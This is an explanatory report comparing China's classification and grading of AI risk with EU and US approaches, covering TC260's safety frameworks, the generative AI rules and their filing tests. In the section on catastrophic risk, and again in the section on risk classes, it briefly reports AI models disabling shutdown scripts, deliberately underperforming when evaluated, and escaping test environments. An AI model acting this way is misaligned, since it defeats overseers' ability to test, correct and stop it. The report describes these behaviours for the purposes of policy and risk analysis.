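# China's classification and grading of AI risk compared with the EU and US approaches

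## What classifying and grading AI by risk means

"Classification and grading" (*fenlei fenji*) is the Chinese government's term for managing artificial intelligence (AI) in two steps. Officials or companies first sort AI risks, or uses of AI, by kind, then rank them by level, which determines how strict the controls are. The phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement published in October 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, data and AI. 郭 and 冯 (2026) quote it in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* to argue for a graded scheme for AI in schools.

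The European Union also regulates AI by level of risk. Its AI Act, a binding law usually pictured as a pyramid, bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on some others and leaves most alone. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that sets no risk levels. All three governments talk about AI in terms of risk. Whether this shared language helps Washington and Beijing work together against the worst outcomes depends a good deal on what each side counts as a risk, what it ranks, and how it ranks it.

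### Kinds and levels

In most of these schemes, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Classification sorts risks by kind, and grading ranks them by level.

A weather service classifies its warnings by kind (wind, flood, heat, ice) and grades them by colour, from yellow up to red. Ice is not a higher level than flood, but a red ice warning outranks a yellow flood warning. A school may close for the red warning and stay open for the yellow one. When duties or measures depend on a level in this way, the level is a risk tier.

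China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, treats classifying and grading AI risks as separate steps. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three categories, without ranking them: flaws in the technology itself, harms that arise when people use it, and knock-on effects for society. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes how the committee introduced grading in the previous version, with five levels from low to extremely serious.

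European officials use the word "classification" differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies and authorities decide whether a system counts as high-risk, which in Chinese terms is grading. Someone who compares a Chinese text on "classification" with a European one may therefore be comparing a list of kinds with a test for a level.

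### How the same facts produce different grades

Assessors commonly grade risk with a matrix. They rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each, multiply the two, and read off a level. For example, a water company might run an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can also adjust the pumps. Its assessors might treat scores of 1–4 as level 1, 5–9 as level 2, 10–14 as level 3, 15–19 as level 4 and 20–25 as level 5.

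| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a bill | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Leak of customer records | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Bad pump setting contaminates the supply | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The assistant's overall level depends on how the company combines the scores, even when the facts are the same. Averaging the scores gives 7.7, which is level 2. If the worst risk sets the overall level, the assistant is level 3. If the worst single rating sets it, however unlikely the event, the assistant is level 5, because contaminated water has a severity of 5.

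This bears on a draft national standard for grading AI applications that TC260 published in July 2026. According to China Briefing, a business advisory publication, assessors are to weigh the probability and severity of each risk, and the overall level then follows the "highest and strictest" applicable standard. The natural reading gives the water company level 3, but a stricter reading would give level 5, so the regulator's interpretation would matter a great deal to a company.

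Matrices also handle rare disasters badly because they multiply ranks rather than actual probabilities and losses. Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, while another reliably kills ten people a year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year for the first and 10 for the second. Suppose also that the matrix rates ten deaths as 3 for severity and anything above 1,000 deaths as 5. The first hazard then scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is level 2, and the second scores 5 × 3 = 15, which is level 4. The matrix reverses the order, partly because the severity scale stops at 5 however many people die. Letting severity alone set the level above some threshold fixes this, but it also means treating some very remote possibilities as urgent.

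Some schemes leave likelihood out or approach it indirectly. China's older system for protecting computer networks has five levels based on whose interests a failure would damage and how badly, not how likely the failure is. For AI, TC260's Framework 3.0 uses the setting of use, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use as indirect indicators of likelihood and severity. For example, use in a hospital makes an error more serious, while having a million users creates more chances for an error and exposes more people to its effects.

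### Four things that can carry a grade

Much of the confusion between national schemes arises because people grade different things: a kind of risk, an application, a model, or an incident that has already happened.

A Chinese industry standard, approved in July 2026 with a start date of 1 November, has companies grade individual risks. 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports that it has four levels: low, medium, high and severe. A small financial loss to an organisation is low, while a shutdown of its key business or a leak of its critical data is severe. Because the standard grades each risk rather than the product as a whole, one product may carry a dozen risks at different levels.

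Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the grade mostly belongs to the application. *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines*, by the law firm CMS, describes two groups of high-risk systems: AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, and AI in listed uses that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The same language model can be part of a high-risk system when an employer uses it to filter job applicants and part of a lightly regulated one when a cook uses it to suggest recipes. TC260's draft standard also grades applications, which can be hard to do. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, while the analysts could not classify the other 40%.

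AI companies tend to grade the model itself by what it can do, regardless of how it is used. Google DeepMind (2025) defines critical capability levels, points at which a model's abilities call for stricter safeguards, and in April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both documents concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

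An incident has already happened, so it is graded by the damage it caused rather than by its likelihood. China's national standard for network security incidents grades them by the importance of the systems affected, the loss of business and the harm to society. OpenAI also deals with incidents in a separate part of its framework, which covers detection, investigation and reporting to outside bodies.

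One language model can carry several unrelated grades at once, and a "high" grade in one has no bearing on the others. European law may treat a tool that filters job applicants as high-risk even though it could not help anyone build a weapon, while an application built on a model that could help may carry hardly any duties. The best-known tiers apply to uses, but the disasters that worry people most come mainly from what a model can do. In response, the EU added a separate category to the AI Act, "systemic risk", for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

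### One Chinese word for safety and security

English distinguishes safety from security, while Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes safety as the prevention of harm in general, as in aviation safety, and security as usually implying an adversary, as in airport security. The difference matters politically. The piece responds to Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator.

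Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. The Chinese drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services, gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" instead. The translators explain that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. Early in 2025 SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, called TC260's own framework the "AI Security Governance Framework", but by September it had switched to "Safety", the word TC260 itself uses in English.

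Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the Chinese term *anquan* can cover the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad, the cybersecurity of AI models, and the control of politically sensitive content. Officials use the term this broadly. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a CAC official, listed five *anquan* challenges in AI, including extreme loss of control and "technological hegemony" (钛媒体, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). An American official may therefore be told, correctly, that China takes AI safety seriously and still misunderstand which dangers the speaker means.

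### Catastrophic risk, and why the two countries might work on it

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or comparable large-scale damage. The usual routes to it are weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260's Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of what look like early signs of loss of control: models that disabled shutdown scripts, that deliberately did worse when they detected an evaluation, and that broke out of test environments into real outside systems.

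There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines "systemic risk" as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A plane crash can kill more people than that, so this threshold is far below a threat to humanity as a whole. European usage also covers other kinds of harm. In a sample framework for companies drafted by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, systemic risks include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society at large, so a harm could qualify without killing anyone.

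One argument for cooperation between the United States and China is that an engineered pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack would not stay in the country whose model helped to make it. Companies in both countries build highly capable models, and safeguards in one country do not cover the other's models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, strengthen this argument. Sheehan and Singer describe how fast Chinese developers have spread them, and note TC260's warning that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The two countries are also racing each other, and each has less reason to hold back if it expects the other to press on.

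The Center for AI Policy observed that American policymakers want superior AI capabilities and want to stop China from catching up. TC260's Framework 3.0 calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risk, but it also lists as an *anquan* risk the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off chips and software. The framework names no country, but the United States is the obvious candidate.

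### The instruments

The texts differ in legal force as much as in method. China's binding rules on generative AI do not sort services into risk levels and depend largely on whether a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The more elaborate Chinese grading schemes are all guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version of TC260's framework, from September 2024, as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the same is true of the third version, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026.

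Non-binding guidance in China can still affect how regulators judge companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for the state broadcaster's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), called Framework 3.0 a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company even though it is not mandatory. Regulators also often use recommended national standards as the benchmark for compliance with binding law, according to China Briefing. Al-Maamari describes the US NIST framework as voluntary and gives the four EU risk tiers in their usual form.

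| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Force | Thing graded | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | CAC and other Chinese agencies | In effect August 2023 | Binding | Services, by the public-opinion test | None; one threshold |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | October 2023 | Non-binding | Left open | None set |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions | Guidance | Risks, judged by features of the application | Five, introduced in 2025 |
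| Draft standard on grading AI applications | TC260 | Draft of July 2026 | Recommended, once final | Applications | Five |
| AI Act | European Union | In force August 2024, applied in stages | Binding | Applications; general-purpose models separately | Four, as usually described |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 2023 | Voluntary | Risks, as each organisation judges them | None |

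## China's generative AI rules

Chinese regulators had spent years grading first computer systems and then data before they turned to AI. Both grading schemes still bind companies that run AI services in China. The first rules for algorithms and chatbots used the vocabulary of these schemes but not their levels.

### Grading computer systems

The older scheme, the multi-level protection scheme, sorts computer systems into five levels. It goes back at least to 2004, when the government sent a notice about it to provincial police and secrecy offices. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, translated the notice as *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004).

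Operators use the matrix below to find a system's level. It comes from the scheme's national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2008). A new edition replaced that standard in 2020, but the same matrix is included in the National Radio and Television Administration's *Classification guide for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2020), which applies the new edition to broadcasters.

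| Interests damaged | Ordinary damage | Serious damage | Especially serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and interests of citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Harm to private interests, however severe, never puts a system above level 2, while even ordinary damage to national security puts it on level 3. The 2020 edition is more explicit about this cap. In Code of China's English version, *Information security technology* (2020), level 2 covers "serious or particularly serious damage" to private rights, whereas the 2008 description mentioned only serious damage.

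Assessors measure damage to private interests against the total interests of the person or organisation affected, but for the other two rows they use the interests of a whole industry or the whole country. A breach that bankrupts a small firm therefore counts as especially serious damage to private interests, yet the firm's system stays at level 2.

Assessors use the matrix to grade a system twice, once for the information it holds and once for the service it provides, and the higher result becomes its level. An emergency-call system that holds few secrets is still level 3 if a breakdown would seriously harm the public.

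The broadcasters' guide recommends level 4 for the system that puts a national broadcaster's programmes on air, because a failure could do especially serious harm to public order and serious harm to national security. It recommends level 3 for the equivalent system at a provincial or county station, and level 2 for systems for making programmes. It doesn't recommend level 5 for any system. A hijacked broadcast ranks high even if nobody is hurt, because the guide counts damage to political stability, national unity and the country's cultural strength as damage to national security.

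An operator can assign level 1 to a system on its own, but level 2 and above require a review by experts, approval from the sector regulator and a check by the police. A cloud platform should, in principle, have at least the level of the systems that run on it. The generative AI rules have no equivalent requirement, so a language model is not assigned a level based on the hospitals or banks that build on it.

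### Grading data

Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law of 2021, the state similarly grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The top level, core data, covers national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Below it is "important data", which ministries and regions list in their own catalogues. A TC260 standard that took effect in October 2024 adds general data as the lowest level, according to *China* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Linklaters.

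These levels carry legal duties and penalties. A company that handles important data must assess its risks periodically and send the reports to regulators. Breaking the rules on core data in a way that endangers national security can bring a fine of 2–10 million yuan, while the fine for a first failure in basic data protection is at most 500,000 yuan. Article 27 links the two schemes by requiring anyone who handles data over a network to protect it on the basis of the multi-level protection scheme.

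An AI company therefore has to consider levels before any AI rule applies to it. Its servers may have one level and its training data and chat logs several, but none of these levels measures how dangerous its model is.

### The 2022 algorithm rules

Regulators first applied grading to AI in rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules reach well beyond news feeds. They cover search filters, systems that dispatch workers to jobs, and algorithms that generate content. Article 23, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), has the CAC and other agencies set up "graded and categorized" management of providers according to:

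- whether the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people
- the kinds of content it carries
- how many users it has
- how important the data it handles is
- how far it interferes with what users do.

Article 23 does not weight its factors, set levels or assign duties to each level. Only the first factor, whether a service can shape opinion or mobilise people, has direct consequences elsewhere in the rules. Providers of such services must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The filing includes the algorithm's type, its field of use and the provider's own assessment of the algorithm.

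A food-delivery platform's dispatch algorithm decides which courier gets which order and influences pay and working hours, so it might well rank high for interference in people's lives. The rules require the platform to protect couriers' rights, but on the text alone, neither a high degree of interference nor a huge number of users triggers a filing.

### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call it China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

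The final text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, calls for classifying and grading AI services in two places. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious graded management by category". Under Article 16, the ministries are to write the detailed "rules or guidelines for corresponding regulation by type and grade". Neither article sets levels, criteria or a deadline.

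Sun and Zeng count Article 3, which contains the grading language, among three pro-business provisions that were missing from the April draft. Companies had complained that the draft was too strict, and graded management offered them the prospect that regulators would leave low-risk services mostly alone. The grading language seems to have been at least as much a promise of fewer duties for low-risk services as a warning of extra duties for high-risk ones, which is how a European reader might understand it.

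The April draft would have required a security assessment for every service offered to the public, while the July text requires one only for services that meet the public-opinion test. The July text also excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An insurer whose staff use a chatbot to summarise claims therefore has no provider duties under the Measures.

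The drafters softened several duties that companies could hardly have met:

- **Training data.** The draft made providers responsible for ensuring that it was true and accurate. The final text requires "effective measures" to improve it.
- **Illegal output.** Providers no longer have three months to make sure that a model cannot produce the same illegal content again. They must stop and remove it, adjust the model and report the matter.
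- **Identity checks.** The drafters deleted the specific requirement that users register under their real names, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted.
- **Profiling.** The final text has no ban on building profiles of users from what they type.
- **Penalties.** The draft's own fines of 10,000–100,000 yuan are gone. This matters less than it seems, because Article 21 still refers to the penalties in the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and regulators can suspend a service.

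The content rules, the draft's main political provisions, hardly changed, although companies won concessions on procedure and engineering. Article 4 still bans output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image or spreads false and harmful information. The July text also applies this ban to users.

### What the public-opinion test triggers

Article 17 sets the only threshold in the Measures for distinguishing between public services. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules.

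The Measures do not define the phrase, which comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments. That regulation covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and similar services, along with anything else that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people. Unlike a forum, a chatbot answers each user separately, but if ten million people ask it about the same protest, its developer has some control over what all of them read. This is presumably why regulators care. The developer of a tool that only drafts lease contracts would have a much stronger case that the phrase does not cover it.

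Companies have an incentive to file even when they are unsure whether they must. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had completed filings by 4 September 2023, within three weeks of the Measures taking effect, and that some may have filed voluntarily to reduce later legal risk. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services, including 238 filed that year. Another 105 products, running on models other companies had already filed, had completed a lighter registration with local offices.

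### One chatbot on its way through filing

A general-purpose chatbot offered to anyone in mainland China falls under the Measures because it serves the public. It would almost certainly also meet the public-opinion test, because it would have a large audience and no limit on topics.

To prepare for the assessment, the company would use GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements, which took effect on 1 November 2025. This recommended standard is written mainly for services that meet the test and is partly intended to support filing and registration. The drafting group included regulators' research institutes and companies that must themselves pass the assessment, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

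The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups. In the English translation by CSET, the company needs at least this many blocked keywords and test questions for each risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
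| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright or trade secrets | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in services with higher safety needs | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

The rules classify risks but do not grade them by level, and assessors do not estimate likelihood or severity. The minimum numbers are the closest thing to a ranking, and they put political content first. The rules have no separate entry for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for loss of control. Instructions for making a bomb would presumably fall under the catch-all for other illegal content.

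The company begins by sampling each source of training data before collecting from it. It rejects the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", here meaning that it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit.

Next it builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update monthly. It also needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer, and the other contains questions that it should not refuse. The main tests then look like this:

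| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| People check the chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Software checks the chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
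| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test keeps companies from avoiding forbidden output by making their chatbots refuse every question about China. It uses questions that a chatbot should answer, which must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other topics. The chatbot may refuse no more than 15 out of 300 such questions.

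A weakness of the 90% pass mark is that it pools all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain just 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten. A chatbot could give a dangerous answer to all ten, lose one percentage point and still pass. The standard counts encouragement to suicide and an insult to someone's reputation as one failed answer each. A scheme that graded risks by severity could make some failures disqualifying on their own.

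The standard also has requirements for the product. The setting that stops the company from training on users' conversations must be no more than four clicks away. The company must warn users that it will suspend service if they keep entering illegal material. It must also employ enough staff to monitor quality and safety, and repeat the safety assessment after an important model update.

The company then files its details, which the 2022 rules allow up to ten working days after launch. The authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the papers are complete. The filing is formally a notification, but in practice it seems to work more like a licence, since the report that Sun and Zeng cite described the first eleven companies as having "received approval" to serve the public.

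CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The tests also rely heavily on questions that each company writes itself, so it can choose easy ones.

### One threshold or a ladder?

All this suggests that the Chinese system has one threshold, for political influence, and no graded levels of risk. The Measures themselves fit this description well. They do not apply to an AI system that controls valves in a chemical plant, where a mistake could kill people, because the plant does not offer the system to the public. But the provider of a chatbot that discusses celebrity gossip with millions of people does need to file. A ranking by likelihood and severity of physical harm would place the valve system above the chatbot.

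A generative AI service can fall outside the Measures, be subject only to their basic duties, or also have to undergo an assessment and file. The basic duties include labelling generated images and video, handling complaints and protecting personal information. The threshold for filing is political, but once a chatbot has to file, assessors also look at privacy, copyright, discrimination and health.

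The 2025 standard also makes a largely non-political distinction by singling out uses such as critical infrastructure, public security, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. Providers in these areas need protective measures that fit "the level of risk and the scenario", and the standard treats inaccurate or useless answers as safety risks in themselves. The EU AI Act treats sensitive uses similarly, but the Chinese standard sets no risk levels for these services, so an assessor can check only whether the company's measures seem proportionate.

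Grading systems outside the AI rules also apply to the same chatbot. Its servers need a level under the protection scheme, and if a bank runs it, its data needs a level too. Linklaters' *China new guidance on classifying data and identifying important data* describes February 2026 guidelines that split financial data into four levels, from core data down to ordinary general data, each with its own protection requirements. The chemical plant's control system would also need a protection level, perhaps a high one. China therefore grades the damage that such a system could do if it failed, but through cybersecurity rules that were not designed to judge whether an AI model makes good decisions.

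China is now starting to grade AI itself through voluntary standards. The industry standard has four risk levels, and TC260's draft has five levels for applications.

With the corrections above, the "one threshold" description is therefore accurate for the binding rules on generative AI, but it does not cover everything a Chinese AI company has to comply with. It also helps explain why Chinese and foreign officials can misunderstand each other about grading. A Chinese official who says that the country manages AI by category and grade is quoting Article 3 correctly, but the binding rules do not set out any grades. TC260's guidance has gone furthest in supplying them.

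## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its five risk levels

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists AI risks with matching technical countermeasures, proposes government policies, and gives safety advice to companies and users. The 2025 version introduced a method for ranking risks on five levels. No version is binding, but TC260 turns parts of them into standards. In July 2026 it published a draft standard under which companies would grade their own AI applications.

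### Three versions in three years

| Version | Release | Who led the drafting | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Inherent and application risks; separate advice for developers, service providers and users |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team | Derivative risks; five risk levels; advice for each stage of a system's life; principles for trustworthy AI |
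| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260, with two institutes under the CAC | Separate headings for AI agents and robots; a framework for managing the risks of agents |

TC260 presented the first version as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. According to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), it also aimed to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes. Its advice was mostly for companies, though, and AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists the document as applying mainly to the private sector. This version mentioned grading AI systems but set no risk levels.

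For the second version, CNCERT brought together research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, so companies that would have to follow any later standard helped describe the risks. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 safety measures for developing, deploying, operating and using AI. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and operators should keep logs. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) similarly describes a shift from a static list of risks to managing a system throughout its life.

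TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework in Jinan at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The main reason for the update was the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed by 央视新闻, dates this change to late 2025. He argues that agents' online actions now affect the physical world, whereas earlier internet regulation mostly dealt with real-world behaviour moving online. The new appendix on agents is nine pages long in Chinese, and the one on grading is three.

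The contents list of version 1.0 has only two classes of risk, inherent and application. SESEC and Wen also count two, and treat derivative risks as an addition made in 2025. Geopolitechs counts three, including derivative risks such as job losses and AI that escapes human control. It seems to have applied the later categories to dangers that TC260 had already mentioned under other headings.

### Inherent, application and derivative risks

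Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology. Version 3.0 lists 17 of them in four groups: models, algorithms, data, and the computing facilities and software that AI runs on. The risks include invented answers, biased training data and attacks that hide malicious instructions in a model's input. TC260 warns that outsiders cannot easily audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. It also warns that users can remove these mechanisms from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy.

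The framework also lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk, which it describes as "certain countries" maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain. The charge of malice reads more like a diplomatic complaint than an engineering assessment. There is a security argument for including export controls, because a hospital that loses access to software updates has a problem whatever the cause. But an embargo is not a flaw in AI technology, and a developer can do little about it beyond finding other suppliers.

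Application risks arise when people use AI, whether they make mistakes or mean harm. For agents, TC260 lists excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. For robots and other AI-controlled machines, it lists perception errors, injuries, emotional manipulation, and failures that spread from one machine to others. In an automated warehouse, for instance, one faulty robot could stop the whole fleet. A separate heading covers damage to cybersecurity.

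Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. In version 2.0 the drafters warned that AI was reducing the value of labour and with it the demand for traditional workers. Sheehan and Singer call this a marked step up from a vague passage in version 1.0. The drafters also worried that people who rely on AI tools would lose the ability to learn and create independently.

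The three classes overlap. TC260 lists AI's possible escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it discusses models that resist shutdown under inherent risks and agents that launch cyberattacks on their own under application risks. Much of the concrete evidence on loss of control therefore appears outside the derivative class.

### From three factors to a level

An assessor assigns each risk one of the five levels based on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

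Suppose an emergency call centre in one city uses AI to translate calls. The scenario is sensitive because a mistranslated address could lead to a death. The system's level of intelligence is modest, since it only translates and a person decides where to send the ambulance, and its scale is limited to one city. If the supplier later lets the system dispatch ambulances itself and sells it across the country, the scenario barely changes, but the level of intelligence and the scale rise sharply, so the risk should move up a level or more.

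Assessors consider the three factors, but there is no formula for turning them into a level, so two competent assessors could put the national dispatch system on different levels. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system in version 2.0 as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and say its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it.

The link between levels and measures is similarly loose. One principle of version 3.0 is that the response should match the grade, and *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state radio website 央广网, presents this as a stronger theme than in earlier versions. In a longer copy of the 央视新闻 interview, Wen describes stricter safety measures where the risk is high and lighter ones where it is low. SESEC's summary of version 2.0 names the five levels but attaches no measures to them. None of these accounts lists a measure that a company must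 take at level 4 but not at level 3. The levels become full risk tiers only when a regulator or a standard attaches duties to them.

This flexibility is practical because bank and hospital regulators know their own sectors better than TC260 does, and the same duties would be unlikely to suit both. However, a "major" risk may lead to quite different treatment in finance than in medicine, which makes the national scale less useful for comparing risks between the two sectors.

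Grading also requires evidence from tests of how systems behave. 央广网 quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, as saying that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a planned system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Until that system works, many grades will rest largely on what companies report about their own products.

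### Where the level names come from

Four of the five level names closely match the incident levels in China's Emergency Response Law, which dates from 2007 and which the legislature revised in 2024. The law ranks natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents by factors such as the harm to society and the extent of the impact. Different English translations make the match hard to see:

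| Level | SESEC's names for Framework 2.0 | China Briefing's names for the draft standard | Emergency Response Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | No equivalent |
| 2 | Moderate | General | Ordinary (*yiban*) |
| 3 | Considerable | Relatively serious | Relatively major (*jiaoda*) |
| 4 | Major | Major | Major (*zhongda*) |
| 5 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major | Especially major (*tebie zhongda*) |

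TC260 probably borrowed the names, though perhaps not directly from the law. The CAC, the regulator that guides TC260, had already used the same four in its 2017 emergency plan for network security incidents. However, neither SESEC nor China Briefing mentions a connection, and the words are also common in Chinese administration. The extra "low" level makes sense for an AI risk scale because most uses of AI probably pose little risk. An emergency law doesn't need to rank events too small to count as emergencies.

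Levels with the same name may not have the same threshold. The State Council's 2007 rules on workplace accidents classify an accident as "especially major" if at least 30 people die. If regulators used a similar cut-off for AI, a factory fire that killed 30 people and an engineered pandemic would both be level 5. That cut-off may be adequate for deciding whether a national authority should get involved, but it would not help set priorities among the worst risks.

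### The draft standard of July 2026

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading AI risks. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) dates the resulting draft to 15 July 2026. The draft is for developers and operators of AI applications and turns the Framework's outline into something closer to a procedure.

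China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes how it works. Assessors first classify the application in three dimensions:

- its scenario, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services
- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- its intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous it is.

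Assessors then identify the risks, using an appendix that lists examples in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Finally, they judge how likely and how severe the risks are and assign a level. The highest and strictest applicable result determines the overall grade.

For example, a bus company might use an AI agent to write messages to passengers and draw up drivers' shifts. A false message about a delay might be level 2, a leak of passengers' travel histories level 3, and a crash caused by an exhausted driver level 4. The application would then be level 4, even if most of its work is harmless. If a human dispatcher approves every shift, a crash becomes less likely and that risk might fall to level 2. The application would then be level 3 because of the possible leak.

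Because the highest result sets a product's risk level, companies have a reason to split their products. If the bus company ran its messaging and shift-planning tools as separate applications, only the shift planner would be level 4.

The Framework's three factors are the scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. The draft also uses the first two, but its third dimension is the task, so scale presumably enters through likelihood and severity. The task dimension separates a system that recommends a valve setting from one that turns the valve. This distinction matters for the chemical plant whose AI system falls outside the Interim Measures because the public cannot use it. The valve system would fit the draft's scheme well, since autonomous control is one of its task types and the physical world is one of its risk domains.

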